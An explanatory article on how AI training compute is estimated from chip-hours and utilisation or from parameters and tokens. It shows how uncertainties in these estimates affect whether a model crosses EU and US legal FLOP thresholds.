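# Uncertainty in Training-Compute Estimates Near Legal FLOP Thresholds

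## Training compute and the legal thresholds based on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used it to decide which models carry extra legal duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, places stricter obligations on a model's provider (the company or body legally responsible for it) once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

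Developers estimate a model's total training compute either from the chips they used and how long they ran them, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Both methods rely on approximations, and developers often have to use them before training has finished. People also disagree about which computation to include in the total. These uncertainties can determine which duties apply when a model is close to a legal threshold, but most models are too far from one for them to matter.

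### How the count reaches 10^25

A large language model is a very long mathematical formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out more or less random, and training changes them a little at a time until the formula predicts text well.

The computer reads the text as tokens, which are short chunks of writing. A common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word splits into several. For each token in the training data, the computer runs a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, it does the formula's multiplications and additions to predict the token from the text before it. In the backward pass, it compares the prediction with the actual token, then works back through the formula to find how changing each parameter would have improved the prediction. After a batch of these passes, the computer adjusts the parameters and moves on to more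 text.

The unit for this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for quantities with a fractional part. FLOP/s, or operations per second, instead measures a chip's speed. Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation more formally as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes those numbers as a subset of the real numbers that computers typically represent as "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". For example, a computer can store 6.25 as the integer 25 with base 2 and exponent −2, since 25 × 2^−2 = 6.25.

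The word "assignment" is a little odd here. In programming, an assignment stores a value without doing any arithmetic on it, and the standard ways of estimating training compute ignore such steps. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how providers should estimate their totals, and its formula also ignores assignments. Under the guidelines, precision doesn't affect the count either, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 32-bit one.

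For a simple model, the arithmetic per token is easy to follow. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs roughly twice as much, so another 4. A full pass, forward and backward, therefore costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the whole training run comes to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The European Commission offers this as an approximation for some large language models in which every token passes through all of the parameters.

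Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, at 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines list the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI training chip, as 989 trillion FLOP/s. At half that speed, a single H100 would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need a little over three weeks.

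Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can use more compute than a larger one. Two of the eight unnamed models that the European Commission works through in its annex show this. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Model C has less than a sixth as many parameters but about eleven times as many training tokens, and it took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute appeals to regulators partly because it reflects both model size and data, so they can set one threshold where they might otherwise need two.

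### The thresholds and their status

Lawmakers and regulators have drawn lines at several orders of magnitude. The main ones stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | An indication that a model is a general-purpose AI model | In use, but not binding |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | The presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra duties | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
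| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California, Senate Bill 53 | Duties for developers of "frontier models" | In force since 2026 |
| 10^26 | New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Similar duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The 10^23 FLOP threshold helps determine whether the AI Act's rules apply to a model as a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission chose it as the amount of compute developers typically use to train a model of about one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and it applies only to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, but they can cover an unusually versatile model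 trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself and applies to cumulative training compute, a broader total than the compute counted for the 10^23 criterion, which is the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. Cumulative training compute covers activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. These include pre-training (the first large run, on a broad body of data), later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

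The Commission has the power to change the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing deadlines for high-risk AI systems among other changes, but it kept the dates for general-purpose models. The rules for these models apply from August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026.

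In the United States, the threshold of 10^26 operations dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers had to report to the federal government on any model above it, or above 10^23 if they had trained the model mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law took effect in 2026, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they depend on revenue as well as compute.

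New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to match California's law. The amended act uses the same 10^26 figure (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration recommended that California add mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not yet law.

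### What changes for a provider above 10^25

Providers of general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP mostly have to produce documents: technical documentation, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training data. Providers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these requirements.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission explains that the provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and keep assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The open-source exemption no longer applies. The provider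 must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Providers often learn this before training is complete because they allocate computing resources in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to keep monitoring it if that estimate is below the threshold.

The provider can contest the classification, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If it does not notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still classify the model and may fine the provider. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

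All of this takes effect at a single compute threshold. In the example above, the 100-billion-parameter model reaches 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP after 16.6 trillion tokens and 1.002 × 10^25 after 16.7 trillion. The two resulting models would be almost identical. Yet an extra 0.6% of training data, or an error of that size in the token count, separates a provider that must write documentation from one that must continually assess risks and notify a regulator. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, but it must take a decision to do so, whereas a model above the threshold is presumed to have systemic risk without any decision.

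### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

An estimate near a threshold can be uncertain for different reasons, which are worth distinguishing because more careful measurement resolves only some of them.

Random error makes a figure somewhat too high on some occasions and somewhat too low on others, with no tendency in either direction. Suppose a provider logs a training run in 100 equal segments that add up to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the figure for each segment is typically off by 10%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the relative error of the total shrinks with the square root of the number of segments. The total is then typically off by 10% / √100 = 1%, or about 10^23 FLOP. The logged total is 2 × 10^23 FLOP below the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a gap of twice the typical error, so the provider can be fairly confident that the true total is also below the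 threshold.

Adding more figures does not reduce systematic error, because the error pushes them all the same way. One likely source is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run actually achieves. Outsiders rarely know it and tend to assume a value. The European Commission assumed 50% for Model H, a language model whose developer had published the number of chip-hours but apparently not the utilisation, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the true utilisation was 40%, that estimate is a quarter too high, and anyone who repeats the calculation with the same assumption will be wrong by the same amount. This hardly matters for Model H, which is well above 10^23 and well below 10^25 either way. On a larger run, however, the same mistake would turn a true total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP into an estimate of about 1.1 × 10^25. The provider can measure its own utilisation, so it is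 much better placed to catch the error than a regulator or researcher working from published figures.

Disagreement over what to count would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Suppose a provider spends 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and another 10^24 on generating 100 batches of synthetic text, of which it keeps the best 10 for training. If it counts only the text it kept, the synthetic data adds 10^23 FLOP and the total is 9.6 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. If it counts everything it generated, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold.

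In the guidelines' example, a provider generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps 10. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider should count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10 it kept. Other cases are less clear. The Commission considers a complete list of what to include infeasible because training methods change so quickly, so it relies on a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Two providers could apply that rule in good faith to the same training run and report different totals. The 30% error margin that the Commission allows does little to resolve this, since it covers how accurately providers estimate the total and not which compute they should include.

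## Estimating compute from chips and hours

A provider can estimate training compute by working out how many operations its chips could have done in the time they ran, then scaling that down to what they actually achieved. The European Commission writes this hardware-based estimate as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. The chips are usually graphics processing units, or GPUs.

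One of the Commission's worked examples is Model B, an image generator with 1 billion parameters. Its model card, a fact sheet that developers publish with a model, gives 200,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100s, the generation of chips before the H100. The Commission takes a peak speed of 300 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) and assumes 50% utilisation:

200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

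The Commission rounds this to 10^23, which is also the threshold in its test for general-purpose models. The developer supplies only the type of chip and the number of hours. With 46% utilisation instead of 50%, the same calculation gives 9.9 × 10^22, just under the threshold.

The assumed utilisation matters more when the estimate is near 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold. Suppose a provider trains a model for 7 million H100-hours, which is 10,000 chips for about 29 days. At the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the chips could have done 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If they ran at 30% of that speed, the total is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the model is below the threshold. At 50%, it is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption of high-impact capabilities applies. The estimate reaches the threshold at a utilisation of about 40%.

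### Chips and hours

Providers know these two inputs best. The software that assigns jobs to machines records which chips each job used and for how long, and a company that rents chips also has the bills. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends that providers record the cluster, duration and measured utilisation for each training phase, along with the assumptions behind their estimate.

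Clusters often change size during training. In that case the Commission has the provider apply the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI, while training its first open-weight model, resized the group of chips doing the training across five configurations during about four weeks of reinforcement learning. Very large clusters also produce a lot of logs, and with 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip.

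Outsiders can get even the number of chips wrong. Reflection AI's racks hold 72 GPUs each, but the company used only 64 per rack for the main training job and kept the rest as spares, which ran less important work in the meantime. The job used 6,144 GPUs in total. Multiplying the number of racks by 72 would give 6,912, which is 12.5% too many.

### Peak speed and number formats

A chip's peak speed depends on the format of the numbers it multiplies. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed but reduces precision. An H100 can do 989 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (FP16 or BF16) and 1,978 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers (FP8). *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026), a paper from Nvidia, derives the 16-bit figure by multiplying the chip's 132 processing units by 4,096 operations per unit per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second.

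The guidelines count operations equally at any precision, but providers have to measure utilisation (U) against the same peak speed (H) they multiply it by. The product is the speed the chip actually reached. An H100 running at 495 TFLOP/s is at 50% of its 16-bit peak or 25% of its 8-bit peak, and either pair gives the right answer. Combining the 50% with the 8-bit peak doubles the estimate.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures the speed of training with 4-bit numbers against the chip's 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, and notes that utilisation on this basis can exceed 100%. The utilisation figure is still usable, provided that it is multiplied by the same 2,500 TFLOP/s when estimating compute. Multiplying it by the 4-bit peak, which is about four times as high, would make the estimate about four times too large.

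Outsiders often have to guess which number format a run used. If they assume 30% utilisation for the run of 7 million H100-hours, the estimate is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers and 1.5 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. The second figure is probably too high, because real training runs don't always speed up as much as the chip's peak speed does. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 GPUs that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When the engineers switched to 16-bit numbers alone for debugging, each chip did roughly as many operations per second as before, so utilisation went up because the peak was lower. Estimates that assume a faster format should therefore assume lower utilisation, but it is hard to know how much lower without measurements.

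Most large runs mix formats to some degree. Erben and colleagues suggest looking only at the format of the matrix multiplications (the large grids of multiplications and additions that make up nearly all of the work) and ignoring the rest. When the matrix multiplications themselves use several formats, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak:

effective peak = total operations ÷ (sum, over the formats, of operations in that format ÷ peak speed in that format)

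If half of the operations are 16-bit and half are 8-bit, an H100's effective peak is 1,319 TFLOP/s. The simple average of the two peaks, 1,484 TFLOP/s, is about 12% too high because the chip spends twice as long on the 16-bit half.

For a cluster with different types of chip, the Commission averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same time at the same utilisation. But suppose a provider trains on 6,000 H100s at 30% utilisation and 4,000 A100s, with a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s, at 50%. Averaging the peaks and the utilisation rates across the 10,000 chips gives an estimate about 14% higher than calculating each type separately, because the averages don't account for the slower chips having the higher utilisation.

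Some chips can also reach a higher peak speed on sparse calculations by skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's "2:4" pattern takes advantage of this by setting half of the parameters in each small block to zero. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters and choose the peak speed accordingly. A provider that trains without the pattern should use the chip's "dense" peak, because the sparse peak could inflate the estimate by a factor of two.

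### What "GPU utilisation" measures

The guidelines ask for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", but their annex does not define the term. Engineers already use it to mean the share of time a chip is busy. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time "during which one or more kernels was executing on the GPU", where a kernel is a program running on the chip. The utilisation function in PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, returns the same figure, according to PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* page. A chip can therefore show 100% even if its kernels use only a small part of its circuits or spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

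The formula needs a different quantity, model FLOP utilisation (MFU). This is the number of operations per second that the model's training requires, as a share of the chips' theoretical peak:

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, recorded MFU and GPU utilisation in almost 3,000 single-chip training runs on six types of GPU. When a chip processed one piece of text at a time, MFU was around 1%, while GPU utilisation on the Nvidia chips was 40% to 55%. With 128 pieces at a time, MFU rose to between 28% and 44%, and GPU utilisation levelled off near 90%. On the one AMD chip, GPU utilisation was 100% throughout. The models were small and the researchers had switched off some of the faster software, so large training runs will have different MFU values. But both figures came from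 the same runs, and the gap between them is large enough to matter for a legal threshold. For the 7 million H100-hours, an MFU of 35% gives 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using 90% GPU utilisation from a monitoring dashboard in place of MFU gives 2.2 × 10^25.

By "utilisation", the Commission almost certainly means something close to model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Its formula multiplies utilisation by the theoretical peak, and 50% is a plausible MFU but would be low as the share of time a chip is busy. Erben and colleagues use a version of the same formula and define utilisation as the throughput a run achieves, as a percentage of peak. Even so, a provider that reads the guidelines literally and copies the utilisation figure from its monitoring software could overestimate its compute and notify the Commission of a model well below the threshold.

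Chips also have more detailed counters. Nvidia's *Profiling* guide describes one that records the share of time the chip's processing units are active, but it counts units that are waiting for memory as active. Another records how often the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are working. *Measuring MFU and job performance*, documentation from the GPU cloud company CoreWeave, treats this second counter as an upper limit on MFU for training that consists mostly of matrix multiplication. It also describes high GPU utilisation with low tensor-core activity as normal for some workloads.

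Pedersen and colleagues estimate MFU from the tensor-core counter by adjusting for clock speed, since a chip slows down when it is hot or short of power. During one sustained matrix multiplication, an H100 averaged 1,352 MHz, compared with the 1,830 MHz used to calculate its peak speed. The method needs no information about the model. In tests on individual matrix multiplications, its estimates were typically off by one to three percentage points, usually too high, partly because chips pad matrices with zeros and then do the extra arithmetic.

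The two measures agreed less well on real training jobs. Across 608 jobs at one company, they differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, which is a lot when the average MFU is 25%. Part of the gap came from errors in the MFU figures, which depend on a correct count of the operations the model needs per token. One job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54%, while the counters measured 26%. The training software had assumed that parts of the model worked on data four times as wide as they really did, and correcting this lowered the MFU to 18%. A provider that had used the original 54% in the formula would have reported about three times the real compute.

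The definition of MFU has a further consequence. If a provider calculates U from tokens per second and operations per token, the chips and their peak speed cancel out:

C = N × L × H × U = L × tokens per second × operations per token

The right-hand side is the number of tokens multiplied by the operations per token, which is the architecture-based estimate. An estimate from logged chip-hours and MFU can therefore look like a separate measurement when it reuses the same operation count, including any mistake in it. Counters on the chip provide a more independent check.

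### Measured utilisation in 2025 and 2026

Erben and colleagues give a typical MFU of 20% to 60% for language models, citing a source from 2022. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which explains how the group estimates compute for its database of AI models, uses a narrower range of 30% to 50% for large training runs. When a developer doesn't publish its utilisation, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models of the same period. For example, it assumed 30% for ImageGPT, which OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days. Even estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident" can be off by a factor of three in either direction.

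Several recent measurements are at or below the bottom of these ranges:

| Training run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering harmful material out of training data | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, average of 608 jobs in 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% |
| Of these, 49 jobs on 1,024 chips | 1,024 H100s | 35% |
| Of these, 9 jobs on 5,888 chips | 5,888 H100s | 14% |
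| Beam pre-training, at steady speed | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |
| Beam pre-training, including slow periods after restarts | 6,144 GB300s | 18% |

Pedersen and colleagues consider 35% to 50% utilisation healthy, but found an average of about 20% over two weeks on a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters. Larger jobs did not always have lower utilisation, and some of the company's jobs were experiments. Beam is more relevant to the thresholds because it is a full-scale pre-training run on current chips. Its GB300s have more than twice the peak speed of an H100, yet at 21% utilisation each ran at about 470 TFLOP/s, less than the 558 per H100 in *Deep Ignorance*. The two models were very different, so this is not a fair test of the chips, but it does show that peak speed alone is a poor guide to the compute a run used.

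Beam's utilisation fell further after pre-training. Reflection AI reports a median MFU of 13.7% for an intermediate stage of training on longer texts, and 7.7% when the texts were even longer. Applying the pre-training utilisation to these later stages would therefore overstate their compute.

No chip reaches its theoretical peak in practice. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the highest speed an H100 can achieve on matrix multiplication, about 80% of the official 989. In a sample test in Nvidia's profiling guide, an A100 reaches 253 TFLOP/s, also about 80% of its peak. Some engineers therefore calculate utilisation relative to the achievable speed. *Deep Ignorance* reports both versions for the same run, 56% of the theoretical peak and 70% of the achievable one. Multiplying the 70% by the theoretical peak would overstate compute by about a quarter. A reported utilisation above about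 80% probably refers to the share of time the chip was busy, or to a peak speed in a different number format.

The compute estimate for Beam depends heavily on the utilisation assumed. Reflection AI pre-trained the model for 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, so the theoretical maximum was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates below all start from that maximum.

| Assumption | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
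|---|---|
| 50% utilisation for the whole period, as in the Commission's examples | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 30% utilisation for the whole period | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 18% utilisation, as measured, for the whole period | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 18% utilisation for the 77% of the period that contributed to the final model | 3.6 × 10^24 |

The last figure is the best of the four and is close to the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that the model's size and training data imply. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and days but used the Commission's 50% would have estimated that pre-training alone exceeded the European threshold, when it actually used little more than a third of the threshold amount.

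### Failures, repeated work and shared chips

The 77% in the last row is the run's goodput, the share of total time spent on steps that survive into the finished model. Beam's pre-training restarted 103 times. After a crash, the software has to detect the failure, find working chips, load the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps done since that copy was saved. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. Speed then took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. Reflection AI also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days.

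Erben and colleagues consider the effect of failures on compute estimates minimal, citing an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced the utilisation of Meta's Llama 3 training run by only about 1%. Beam lost much more. About a sixth of its time, excluding 1.7 days of other use, produced no lasting training progress. Infrastructure fixes raised its goodput to 92% for the final fifth of the training steps, so losses can also vary a lot within a run.

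The provider therefore has to match its hours to its utilisation figure. Beam's 18% is an average over the time when the chips were running training steps, so it applies only to those hours. Averaged over all 21.9 days, useful utilisation was about 14%. Using 18% with the full 21.9 days overstates the compute that went into the final model by 30%. The guidelines define utilisation as an average over the whole duration of use, which suggests using 14%. They don't mention steps lost in a crash and repeated. A provider could reasonably leave out the lost attempts, since they contributed nothing to the model's capabilities, but chip counters will include them.

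Counters also include the operations used to recompute activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Storing all activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chip discard some and calculate them again. The backward pass takes about as many operations as two forward passes, so recomputing every activation raises the total by about a third, from three forward passes to four, without changing what the model learns.

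The Commission allows providers to leave out recomputation, but to do so they need to know whether their utilisation figure includes it. Reflection AI's MFU excludes recomputation, whereas chip counters include it. Pedersen and colleagues describe a video-generation model whose training software reported 26% utilisation while the chip counters showed 34%. Adding the recomputed operations to the software's count raised its figure to 33%. If chip counters showed 45% utilisation for the hypothetical run of 7 million H100-hours, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the provider had recomputed every activation, it could subtract a quarter of that, leaving 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

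Shared chips are harder to correct for. Suppose a GPU trains one model with 16-bit numbers while another model generates text on it with 8-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues point out that the utilisation figure doesn't separate the two jobs. They recommend using the peak speed of the smallest number format, here 8-bit, and accepting that the estimate may be too high. They expect such sharing to be rare in the largest training runs because it complicates memory use.

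A similar problem arises when only part of the work on a chip counts towards the legal total. The guidelines let providers exclude safety evaluations, for example, but a provider that runs evaluations and training on the same chips at the same time can't tell from the utilisation figure how much to subtract. Erben and colleagues note that the provider could move the excluded work to separate chips, though communication between the two groups of chips might slow training.

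## Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

A provider can also calculate a training run's compute from the model's design, without looking at the chips. The European Commission calls this the architecture-based approach, which multiplies the number of full passes (forward and backward) by the number of operations in each one. For a language model, this usually becomes C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A provider can work this out before training starts, once it has chosen the model's size and the amount of data. But the 6, P and D all rest on assumptions that fail for some models.

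### Where the 6 comes from

The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The model performs these operations when it multiplies a matrix (a grid of parameters) by the list of numbers that represents the token.

The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because it needs two matrix products of the same size, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains. One product gives the effect of each parameter on the prediction error, which training uses to adjust the parameter. The other gives the effect of each input to the matrix, which the previous layer needs for its own backward step. Each product uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token, as does the forward pass, for a total of 6.

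This count treats a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, although chips usually do both in a single step called a multiply-accumulate. Some engineers count that step as one operation, as does *Reviser* (2026), a paper on a model that writes and edits text. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on AI-written training software, counts it as two. Counting it as one would reduce the factor of 6 to 3. The estimate for the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would then fall from 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP to 5.1 × 10^24, well below the European threshold.

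For legal purposes, a multiply-accumulate is better counted as two operations. The AI Act's definition covers any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers, and the Commission's factor of 6 is correct only if multiplications and additions count separately. Chip makers also count them separately when they state peak speeds, which is why Epoch AI converts every multiply-accumulate into 2 FLOP. A provider that takes its operations per token from a tool that counts multiply-accumulates, and doesn't convert them, will report half its actual compute.

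The formula also leaves out minor steps, such as rescaling the numbers inside the model, which Erben and colleagues consider negligible.

### Which parameters to count

The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which is slightly too many even for an ordinary language model. The total includes the input embedding, a large table from which the computer reads one row of parameters for each token. It does this without multiplication, so these parameters add no FLOP.

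Epoch AI's worked example is the translation model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind most current language models. The model had 213 million parameters, about 62 million of them in lookup tables. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 with all 213 million parameters, which is more than a third too high, and 6.8 × 10^18 without the lookup tables.

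Models also have a vocabulary-sized matrix at the output, where the computer does multiply, so its parameters count in full. Some models use one table for both jobs, and then it has to stay in P. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the Commission's reference for the formula, leaves all embedding parameters out of P. The choice hardly affects the estimate for the largest models. In Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, one such table holds about 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the total. In the 8-billion-parameter model tested in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, it holds 6.5%.

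Mixture-of-experts models replace some of their layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The formula should include only the parameters a token uses, called its active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follows this convention in its compute estimates for open models, as do Erben and colleagues.

Using total instead of active parameters can greatly overstate training compute. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) gives rumoured figures for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth of 288 billion active parameters out of about 2 trillion. Training such a model on 5 trillion tokens would take 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, based on active parameters. Using total parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold.

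The Commission offers its formula only for some dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. A provider of a mixture-of-experts model has to use the general rule of counting operations per pass. Software can use the wrong parameter count without anyone noticing. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, includes a tool that uses the total parameter count whenever the active count is unavailable.

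**Frozen parameters.** Developers sometimes hold part of a model fixed while they train the rest, for example when they add speech to a finished language model. A frozen parameter still takes part in the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per token. In the backward pass, the computer skips the product that would have adjusted the parameter, but it still needs the one that carries the error back to earlier layers. That makes 4 FLOP instead of 6, and Erben and colleagues give the formula

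C ≈ (2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

If a provider freezes a language model of 100 billion parameters and trains a new component of 1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting 6 FLOP per token for every parameter would give 6.1 × 10^23, about 50% more. Counting only the trained parameters would give 6 × 10^21, which is far too low because almost all of the computation takes place in the frozen part.

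The figure of 4 FLOPs per parameter per token for frozen layers depends on where those layers are. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a speech component that turns audio into token-like inputs for an unchanged language model. Gradients must pass back through the whole language model to reach that component, so 4 is right. If the frozen layers come before everything being trained, the backward pass never reaches them and they use only 2.

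### Tokens processed and tokens collected

D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, which can be much larger than the dataset. Model G, one of the Commission's worked examples, has 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of only 61 billion tokens. Its developer trained on that dataset for 164 epochs, or full passes, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An outsider who knew the size of the dataset but not the number of epochs would estimate 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, a hundred times below the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, which the model actually exceeds.

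Some training methods process each token more than once per epoch. Diffusion language models, for example, learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) describes a common version called block diffusion. In each training step, the model reads a clean copy of the text as well as one with tokens hidden, so the step takes about twice as much compute as it would for an ordinary model of the same size. A provider that put only the length of its text into the formula would report about half of the compute it used.

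### Attention and long texts

Models process text in sequences of a fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens. In a step called attention, the model scores pairs of tokens in a sequence for relevance, then uses the scores to combine information from them. Each of these operations is a matrix product of numbers the model has just calculated, not parameters, so 6 × P × D omits both. The compute they need per token also grows with sequence length, because there are more tokens to compare.

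The usual correction comes from Google's 2022 paper on its language model PaLM. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives it as

operations per token = 6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (separate comparisons that run side by side in each layer), Q the size of each head, and T the sequence length. H × Q is normally the model's width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The 12 comes from two products at 2 FLOP each, times three because the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass.

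*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* applies essentially this formula to its 8-billion-parameter model and gets 57.9 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 8,192 tokens. Attention accounts for 12.9 billion of these, or 22%.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Its parameters cost 6 × 405 billion = 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP per token. With 8,192-token sequences, the attention term is

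12 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192 ≈ 2.0 × 10^11

which adds about 8%. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, it is 16 times larger and exceeds the cost of the parameters.

A model that learns to predict the next token may only look at earlier tokens, so on average it needs only half of the pairs. According to MaxText's *Performance metrics*, documentation for an open-source training framework, its developers used to count every pair and now count half, which reduces the attention coefficient from 12 to 6. Kaplan and colleagues' attention term also has a coefficient of 6 once the backward pass is included. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) uses 6 as well, but because it counts every pair and leaves out the second product.

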